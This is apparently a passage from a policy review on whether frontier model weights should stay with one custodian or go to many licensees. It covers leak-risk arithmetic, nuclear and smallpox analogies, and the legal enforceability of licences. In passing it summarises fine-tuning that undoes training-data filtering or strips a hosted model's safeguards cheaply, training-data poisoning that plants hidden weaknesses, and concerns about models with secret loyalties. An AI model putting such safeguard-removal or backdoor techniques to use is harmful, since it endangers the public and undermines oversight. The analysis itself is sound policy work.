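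Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models in matched pairs, one with viral data and one without. The models learn from proteins written as strings of letters, and have between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers measured how well each model filled in hidden letters and predicted the effects of mutations, and how well its internal calculations revealed which parts of a protein touch when it folds, even though they are far apart in the string.

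Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse with viruses and had little effect on anything else. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but almost as much for other proteins. Most of the decline was in retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model's predictions of mutations had worsened.

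Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Even in the most expensive case, full recovery on the hidden-letter test took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or $79. Assuming six operations per weight per token, that is less than half a percent of the computation used for the original training.

In these experiments, larger models took more training to restore, both in total and as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues think that the amount required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford, who ran similar tests on text models with up to 1.8 billion weights, found instead that the share fell as models grew. Both sets of models are far smaller than Heron, so it is unclear whether filtering would hold up better in a model of that size.

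If a custodian restricted only the viral data, a filtered model could still get better at predictions about viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its predictions of mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before any fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same data and stayed ahead.

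The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped well short of the usual amount of training, which may have made filtering look weaker than it is. They measured skill with viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert that skill into a level of danger. The $79 figure also excludes the work of finding the data, a reasonable omission for viral proteins because their sequences are public.

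The models needed data from a virus family to do well on it, which is encouraging for efforts to control data, but a custodian can do little about sequences that anyone can download. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore aim their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels at newly created data. They argue that releasing the weights of biological models would be less worrying if dangerous new data stayed under control.

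Maiwald and colleagues also describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. The team did not publish its models, the withheld data or the fine-tuning code.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with web access, and at practice hacking exercises. In both fields, the fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, which was then available only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the capability level at which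 its policy calls for stronger safeguards.

The second comparison was with models that anyone could already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one of these models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might marginally raise the biological capability of open-weight models without substantially advancing it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

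Zhang, who wrote the thesis on attackers' resources, finds the same test results more alarming. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So the small marginal risk reflects how capable open-weight models already were, as much as any weakness in gpt-oss. The test may also be too easy to separate the models, since so many of them score alike.

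OpenAI had a commercial interest in the results of its tests, but also had better training tools than most attackers would have. The tests cover only the methods available in August 2025, and anyone who holds the weights can apply later ones.

Participants in the laboratory trial's model group could use o3 without safety classifiers, and o3 outperformed even the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm. This indirectly suggests that gpt-oss probably would not have given the same novices much more help than they got. The inference does not extend to a professional team that can do its own fine-tuning.

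### Skilled attackers, real attacks and access rules

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but they may not be the most dangerous users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Experienced biologists can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes, but nobody seems to have published a trial of them using models in a laboratory. A well-funded group with years to spend would be even harder to recruit and observe.

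Developers have had to judge these cases without such trials. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. In June, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

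The trials also cannot be checked against a real case. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that no biological attack that relied on AI has yet happened, and successful biological attacks of any kind are very rare. Few people want to carry one out, and those who do seldom have the expertise. A trial recruits willing participants and gives them a goal, so it cannot measure how many people would try. A 1.4-fold increase in success would be expected to add far more successful attacks if three thousand people in the world were trying than if three were.

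None of these experiments compared one access regime with another. Everyone in Hong's model group had the same models on the same terms. To compare central custody with distributed licensing, researchers would also need to know how many malicious users get through vetting, how often someone steals or passes on a copy, and whether anyone notices. These depend on institutions, and a laboratory trial does not measure them.

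Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing hosted access, since their novices used models on servers. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses. A custodian who holds every copy can refuse such requests only after recognising them, and these participants were answering test questions, not planning an attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions during 2025, according to Hindustan Times, so the same questions might be refused more often today.

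## The arguments for one custodian and for many licensed holders

The case for central custody usually starts with the idea that every extra copy of a dangerous file is another chance for someone to steal it. There are no good statistics on how often such thefts happen, but a short calculation shows how much the number of copies could matter.

Suppose n organisations each hold Heron's weights, and each independently has probability p of leaking them in a given year. The probability that none of them leaks the weights that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. All leak probabilities below are invented.

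If each holder independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, fifty holders have a 39.5% chance of at least one. A single custodian with a 5% chance of a leak would be safer than even six such holders, whose joint risk is 5.9%. But fifty holders at 0.1% each would have a joint risk of 4.9%, about the same as the custodian's. Advocates of licensing therefore have to show that ordinary licensees could reach and maintain a very high standard of security, while advocates of custody have to show that the custodian would not be much less secure than a typical licensee.

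The formula treats a year with one leak the same as a year with ten. This is nearly right for weights, since anyone with one copy can make more. The formula also ignores who gets the copy, which matters a good deal. A spy agency that steals Heron will probably keep it to itself, which helps ordinary criminals far less than a posting on a public website would.

### Uneven holders, shared flaws and stronger attackers

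In practice, some licensees would be less careful than others. If 49 holders each have a 0.1% risk of a leak and the fiftieth has a 20% risk, the chance of at least one leak is 23.8%. Without the fiftieth holder it is 4.8%. One careless holder can therefore account for most of a licensing scheme's risk, and an attacker who can choose a target will look for that holder.

Failures may also be connected, because many holders run the same software. Suppose a flaw in that software accounts for half of each holder's 1% risk. There is then a 0.5% chance that someone exploits it and takes all fifty copies, and each holder has a separate 0.5% risk. The chance of at least one leak falls to 22.6%, although the average number of stolen copies stays about the same, because more of the thefts happen together and more years have none. Fifty thefts of the same file are hardly worse than one. If the shared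 flaw adds to the original 1% risk instead, the chance of at least one leak rises to 39.8%.

Critics of custody object that a single custodian attracts the strongest attackers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not necessarily states. If a determined state raised the custodian's risk from 5% to 40%, custody would lose its whole advantage over fifty licensees at 1% each. But the same state could steal an identical file from a licensee. The custodian is a more attractive target only if it holds something licensees don't, such as the training code or the next model.

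The objection is stronger against Shevlane's central hub for many developers' models. If ten developers each hold one model and each has an independent 5% risk of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one model is lost is 40.1%. A hub with the same risk has a 5% chance of losing all ten. The average loss is half a model a year in both cases. The hub looks better if one leaked model is nearly as bad as ten, and worse if its size attracts attackers who would have left the separate developers alone.

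### The cost of refusing access

Even in years when nothing leaks, custody also denies copies to some people with good reasons to hold one. Suppose each of the fifty licensees gains one unit of benefit a year from its own copy, beyond what hosted access would give it. Licensing then produces 50 units and adds 34.5 percentage points to the risk of a leak. The benefit equals the added expected damage when a leak does about 145 units of damage (50 ÷ 0.345). People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the regime, because one thinks a leak would cause a few embarrassing headlines and another thinks it could cause a pandemic.

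The benefit can include security. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its servers, the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Reflection, argues from this case that commercial safeguards hamper defenders more than sophisticated attackers, who already have capable models. Custody as companies now practise it has this drawback, but other forms of custody may reduce it, since a custodian could have verified Hugging Face's security team in advance and let its requests through.

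### How long custody matters

How long Heron is worth guarding depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

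Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch's uncertainty range for each score is about 11 points wide, so the lag between any single pair of models means little.

The lag also varies by subject. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). AISI's figure for 2025 was six to ten months, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. On Epoch AI's general index, by contrast, the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's earlier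 estimate was three months. It is therefore unclear whether open-weight models are catching up overall.

Both estimates could be too short for judging custody. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. A company may also finish a model months before releasing it, and a thief could take the weights during that time.

If leaks are equally likely at any time of year, the chance of at least one leak within m months is 1 − (1 − p)^(nm/12). The table shows this chance for the invented risks.

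| Holders | Yearly risk for each | Four months | Seven months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Six licensees | 1% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Fifty licensees | 1% | 15.4% | 25.4% | 39.5% |
| Fifty licensees | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

With a four-month lag, the risk from fifty licensees at 1% each falls from 39.5% to about 15%, and the advantage of a single custodian shrinks from 34.5 percentage points to less than 14. This weakens the case for guarding any particular model much more than the case for a permanent custodian, because developers keep producing new models. If a new frontier model replaces the old one every four months, there are three periods a year in which licensees could leak a model that nobody can yet download, and the yearly chance of such a leak is again 39.5%.

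A custodian that hosts a model may also shorten the lag, because rivals can train their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot copied some of Fable's capabilities even though Anthropic kept the weights.

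The value of a few months' warning depends on what defenders can do in that time. NTIA regards closed models as a good indicator of what open-weight models will later be able to do, and wants the government to encourage or require audits of the strongest closed models. Four months is often long enough to write and distribute a security patch, but much too short to prepare for a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

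### Proposals for an international custodian

The most thorough proposal for central custody would put all frontier research, as well as the weights, in one place. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international facility with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual work.) A treaty would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Cloud companies would enforce the limit first, and member states would later track specialised chips and restrict their export.

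The facility would resemble a nuclear weapons site, with no internet connection, patrolling guards, and staff who work in separate compartments and face prison for disclosing secrets. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results that the consortium had checked for safety. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was passing designs to the Soviet Union.

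They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, one thirty-sixth of what Heron's training took. According to Epoch, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10²⁴, so a ban at this level would now cover models that people all over the world have already downloaded. Hausenloy and colleagues expected better methods to reduce the computation needed to train strong models, and proposed lowering the limit over time, which would bring more and more developers under the ban.

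Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that one institution might do safety research more slowly than many competing groups, and they offer a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. If nine laboratories held the same weights, and each had the same hypothetical 5% yearly risk of a leak as the custodian, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 37%. Sharing ideas among the laboratories while keeping the weights at one of them would avoid most of that increase, but it would restrict what the others could study. They leave aside how to persuade countries to accept the moratorium.

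Under Belfield's more gradual scheme, governments would regulate frontier training at home, eventually by approving each large run in advance. An international agency would harmonise these rules and check compliance. Countries that failed its checks could not import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and their companies could also carry out frontier training jointly at highly secure facilities, which Belfield thinks would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one country or a few technology companies.

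The partners in a joint project would still need a way to use the finished model. If the project hosted the model, it could correct it and stop misuse, but each partner would depend on the project for service and might have to reveal sensitive questions to it. Giving a copy to a licensed national body in each country would offer the partners independence and privacy, but the project would lose technical control. If twenty national bodies each had an independent 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 18.2%. A government might accept hosted access for its hospitals and still insist on its own copy for defence.

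### The nuclear comparison

In 1946, the United States proposed to the United Nations an international custodian for nuclear technology. Under the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, the custodian would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license the less dangerous ones. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

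Historians disagree about how sincere either side was, but the order of concessions would be a problem for MAGIC too. Either the leading country would have to hand over its advantage before it knew that the custodian worked, or its rivals would have to stop while they were behind. A rival that expects to catch up within months has little reason to agree to stop.

The less ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left five recognised powers with nuclear weapons and let other countries use nuclear energy under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors rely heavily on accounting. They take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550. If inspectors find 541, 9 kilograms are missing,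 more than the 8 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Measurement errors can hide a diversion in a large plant, but any theft does reduce the amount left.

The same method fails for weights. Suppose an inspector registers five copies of Heron and an intruder duplicates one. At the next inspection, all five are present and unaltered, so the inventory matches the register. To check for a sixth copy, the inspector would have to search every storage device the intruder might have used.

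An inspector could instead measure how much data leaves the building. If the custodian's servers can send out no more than ten gigabytes a day, copying Heron's 800 gigabytes out over the network would take at least 80 days. The limit would still allow about 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary answers a day, at four bytes per token. It suits a custodian that sends out text. It would not stop an employee from leaving with a copy on a drive, and under distributed licensing every licensee would need its own meter.

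Belfield's comparison with nuclear energy rests mainly on chips, which inspectors can count. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A frontier training run also needs a huge, visible data centre. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced that need. Even if that need remains, chip controls are better at preventing the creation of a new Heron than the use of a stolen one. Training Heron took 100 million processor-hours, but it runs on sixteen processors, which inspectors would have little hope of finding.

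### The last stocks of smallpox

Smallpox virus is a closer comparison than plutonium, because it can be copied. A laboratory worker who takes a trace of it can grow more, and the original stock looks the same as before. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since 1984 only two sites have had permission to keep the virus. They are now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. A WHO committee reviews proposed research, and WHO teams inspect both sites.

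Neither site has caused a known outbreak since then, which is evidence that custody at very few sites can work for decades. But in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington, and at least one still contained live virus. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. If he was right, one of the two custodians was itself a danger, and WHO oversight did not stop it from making the weapon.

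Smallpox custody also has something like an open-weight lag, though a much longer one. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA. The smallpox genome is public, so guarding the vials now protects only against people who cannot make the virus from its sequence.

Very few people need live smallpox virus, whereas millions use frontier models for everyday work. Hosted access can meet much of that demand without more copies of the weights, but it gives the custodian far more customers to vet than WHO has ever had. Hazardous data that a developer withheld from training resembles the smallpox stocks more closely, because few people have a good reason to use it.

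### Concentrated power

A custodian could abuse what it holds even if it never leaks anything. Forethought, a research organisation, has published two papers on this danger. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose merging the leading Western projects, mainly because a merger would concentrate power. Several projects can check one another, and a customer or government that distrusts one can turn to another. Hadshar and Davidson find the effects of a merger on security and on rivalry with China hard to predict.

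*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how abuse might lead to a seizure of power. A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and it may fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The paper's main concerns are systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities for a small group. Central custody most directly affects exclusive access, because the custodian decides who else may use the model.

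Distributing weights more widely would let more people look for secret loyalties in a model, though they might not find any. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a hidden weakness in a language model. It says that checking an open-weight model for hidden instructions is difficult, if not impossible.

Defenders of custody can reply, as Shevlane did, that an outside body can set the custodian's rules. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that an international membership supervise the custodian. A technical lock could require the consent of three of five keyholders for any unusual use. Two colluding keyholders could then not approve such a use, but any three could deny access to everyone else, and those three might all answer to the same government.

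Licensing doesn't necessarily spread power widely either. Fifty licensees who owe their permits to one ministry have good reason to please it. A copy is also of little use without computing power, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15%. The danger of a coup by someone with exclusive access has to be weighed against the danger of an attack by one of many people with copies, and there is no common scale for the two. A handful of independent holders may be nearly as good as fifty at meeting the power objection, and is much safer according to the leak formula.

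Concentration can do harm even if nobody attempts a coup. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI services that American businesses use through APIs. It warns that a fault, price rise or government order at one of them could disrupt everything built on its services. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*), so depending on a provider can also mean depending on its government. Open weights protect users against a cut-off, but they offer less protection against shared faults, because businesses that run the same downloaded model share its flaws.

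AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes reliance on a few closed providers as "digital feudalism". It accepts that developers may be unable to withdraw a dangerous open-weight model. It would still permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Developers might have to get an outside evaluation and record their reasons for a release. The argument relied partly on the judgement that the best models of August 2025 gave malicious users only negligible advantages. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 makes that judgement hard to defend for frontier models, but the argument for requiring evidence about each model still applies.

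### The positions of 2026

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching the performance of American frontier models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first appeared with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI soon joined. CBS News counted more than 70 companies, and the number passed 270 by August.

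The letter argues on economic grounds that open weights let organisations build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that outsiders cannot see all the ways a closed model fails, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They say many independent researchers could find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also ask for better access to computing power and shared datasets.

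The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Users of a program install a fix because they want it, but a malicious user of an open-weight model can keep the old version. The argument about single points of failure is stronger for service reliability than for secrecy. A hospital is safer with three suppliers that can replace one another, but each extra holder of a secret adds another way for it to leak.

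Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, perhaps in secret, in which case it would make no difference whether anyone published the weights.

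Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to apply worldwide to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence could take years.

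The two sides were closer than they seemed, since Amodei did not ask for a single custodian and the signatories did not deny the risks. The answer to their factual disagreement about attack and defence may well differ by field. Defenders of computer networks can use a new model on the day they download it, which supports the letter's position, whereas vaccines take time to make and distribute, which supports Amodei's. Their disagreement over rules is about what happens before release. If a model that fails a mandatory test cannot be released, the test amounts to a government licence, which the signatories might well count as a restriction.

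Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia gains from a world of many small builders who all need chips, and that Meta's free models undercut its closed rivals at no cost to its advertising business. It adds that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already have computing power. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models, and later signed a letter defending distillation as a legitimate technique. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason to give both sides' predictions less weight than test results.

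Commentators also disagree over whether government risk reviews should cover open-weight models. Tech Policy Press argues that a model whose weights will be published should be tested at least as rigorously as a hosted one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that users will soon modify the model, so the official result could be out of date within days, and that compulsory tests would lead to a licensing system that favours large companies. The point about modification is a good reason to test how dangerous a model becomes after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is a weaker reason not to test at all, because a model may be dangerous before anyone modifies it.

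Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees the danger in restricting models without offering a supervised alternative. People would then turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, where nobody can monitor them. Restrictions would also make most countries more dependent on foreign companies, because few can train a frontier model themselves. Gomes expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where they can be monitored. He would prefer to distribute weights widely and use chips that can certify what computation they are performing, under an international body comparable to the IAEA.

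His evidence for displacement is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and in a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases show people evading restrictions, but neither shows how many dangerous users would have behaved better under a more open regime. Gomes also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service undermined its safeguards for less than $0.20. Hosting alone therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it does let a custodian vet or close its fine-tuning service, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. The certifying chips would help only as they replaced older ones, and whoever controlled the certification would also hold considerable central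 power.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbour that leading AI companies want. This legal protection would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of forming a cartel. Companies that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. They could keep their newest models closed, and everyone else could plan around regular American releases instead of relying on Chinese ones.

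This would use the open-weight lag deliberately, by keeping a new model in custody and releasing a suitable one later. But the released models are meant to beat their Chinese rivals, and a model that beats every open-weight model in some respect adds to what a malicious user can download. Its marginal risk is therefore not zero, even if a stronger closed model exists. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the range of models both competitive enough and safe enough to release may be narrow. For a model with dangerous biological skills, there may be no such range, at least until defences improve or someone else releases an equivalent.

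## Legal analysis and audits of licence terms

Once a supplier has handed over model weights, it relies on the law to control how they are used. Developers often present their licence terms as a safeguard. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's NTIA asked whether open models might make AI less fair in areas such as health care and criminal justice, and Meta replied partly by citing its policy forbidding high-risk uses of Llama 2. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that American courts would enforce most such terms.

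Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights under a licence that forbids using them for weapons or warfare. Kestrel, an American company, downloads them, fine-tunes Heron to pick targets for armed drones, and advertises the product at a trade fair. The developer picks up a brochure there, so it can easily prove what Kestrel did.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would help the developer most, because it binds even people who never agreed to the licence. But US copyright protects only works with a human author, and Henderson and Lemley think weights probably don't qualify. Heron's developer chose the data and the training method, but an automated process set each of the 400 billion weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person prompting an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and generally refuses to register the result as that person's work. A developer's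 control over individual weights is at least as indirect. Weights also act as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, which the Copyright Act excludes from protection.

Compiled software is a counter-example. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot easily read it. Kestrel also copied Heron's file in full, as a software pirate would. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas Heron's weights have no human-written original.

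The developer could instead claim copyright in its training dataset as a compilation, but automated filtering of other people's web pages involves little creative selection, and a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as a copy. The developer could also write some original works, train Heron to memorise them, and argue that the file contains copies. That argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work. Copyright may well protect the program that runs Heron, but Kestrel can use a different program.

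Even if the copyright is valid, breaching the weapons clause might not infringe it. US courts distinguish between a condition of a copyright licence, whose breach can be infringement, and a separate promise, which only contract law enforces. The weapons clause limits what Kestrel does with Heron more than how Kestrel copies it, so a court might treat it as a promise. All this is prediction, since Henderson and Lemley reason from cases about software and AI output and cite no ruling on weights.

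### Accepting the terms

Without copyright, the developer needs a contract. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, and usually refuse to enforce terms behind an obscure link. They vary on whether to enforce terms when a sign-in page merely states that continuing means accepting. In 2025, anyone downloading Llama or the image generator Stable Diffusion from the official repository had to click to accept the terms. If Kestrel required the same for Heron, it probably made a contract.

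Henderson and Lemley think any developer could easily meet this requirement on its own site. Other sites are harder to control because people often re-upload open weights there without asking users to accept any terms. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a company that collects web data, had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had gathered only data visible without logging in, and the court held that the company did not need an account bound by those terms to do so.

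### When copyright law overrides a contract

A valid contract can still be unenforceable because of pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law mainly governs contracts in the United States, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Pre-emption can apply even if nobody owns a copyright in the material. Otherwise, a website could use its terms to restrict the use of facts and ideas that Congress chose to leave free for anyone to use.

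Federal appeals courts disagree about how far the rule goes. In 1996 the court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld a licence that came with a database of telephone listings and forbade commercial use. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many other courts have followed it. In 2022, however, the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying, which only copyright law can do.

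William Alsup, a federal judge in California, applied a broader test in 2024, asking whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. The social media company X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts that X did not own. Alsup ruled that X's terms, which it imposed on hundreds of millions of users, would amount to a private copyright system. He said the case did not involve a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, and that state privacy laws would raise different issues.

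Kestrel's lawyers would compare the weapons clause to the terms Genius tried to enforce. The developer would answer that it objects to armed drones rather than copying. Many courts let a contract claim proceed if it involves something beyond copying that changes the nature of the claim, and a harmful purpose may be enough. Henderson and Lemley therefore think narrow safety terms are more likely to survive than bans on training rival models, which closely resemble the terms in the Genius case and may also breach competition law. Alsup's test is riskier for the developer, because even a rule about weapons could be a private law over something nobody owns. But Henderson and Lemley think the public interest in preventing serious harm should count in the developer's favour.

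The developer might even benefit from losing the copyright argument. In 2004 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that ideas fall entirely outside the scope of copyright, so the Copyright Act does not override state claims about them. A court that viewed weights the same way would not let the Act override the contract. Henderson and Lemley consider the 2004 decision a mistake and hope other courts will ignore it.

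### Copies from someone else

Now suppose Kestrel never visited the official page. A student accepted the licence there and re-uploaded Heron to another site without the licence, and Kestrel downloaded that copy. Kestrel has not agreed to any terms, so the developer has no contract to enforce against it.

Traditional open-source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright. However many people a copy of the program has passed through, anyone who copies it needs permission, which comes with conditions. If nobody owns a copyright in Heron's weights, Kestrel doesn't need permission. If the licence required the student to pass on its terms, the developer could sue him, but he probably has little money and a judgment against him would not stop Kestrel.

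Courts have occasionally enforced terms that bind each new owner of an object. According to Henderson and Lemley, these cases generally involved terms attached to a specific thing, such as software that shows its licence to every user. A weights file does not display anything, and Kestrel chooses the program that runs it.

This gap in the law matters for misuse because users can choose which copy to download. Someone who plans to break the weapons clause will take the copy without it, so the contract mainly binds people who had no such plan.

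### What a court could order

Even if Kestrel accepted the licence and a court finds a breach, the developer still needs a useful remedy. Damages normally compensate the claimant, and a developer that gave Heron away would struggle to show how much it lost. The people the drones injure are not parties to the contract. An order to stop using Heron would be far more useful than damages, but the developer would first have to win every earlier argument. Cancelling the licence achieves little if Kestrel doesn't need one to use Heron.

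Other laws add little protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that getting round a model's safeguards does not violate this ban. The main federal law against hacking is also a poor fit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break that law merely by using their access for a forbidden purpose. Kestrel has the whole file on its own machines, so removing Heron's refusals hardly counts as breaking into a computer system. Trade secret law does not protect something the developer has published.

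When their article appeared in June 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, though breaches were common. For example, Stable Diffusion's licence forbade harmful uses, but people widely used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent.

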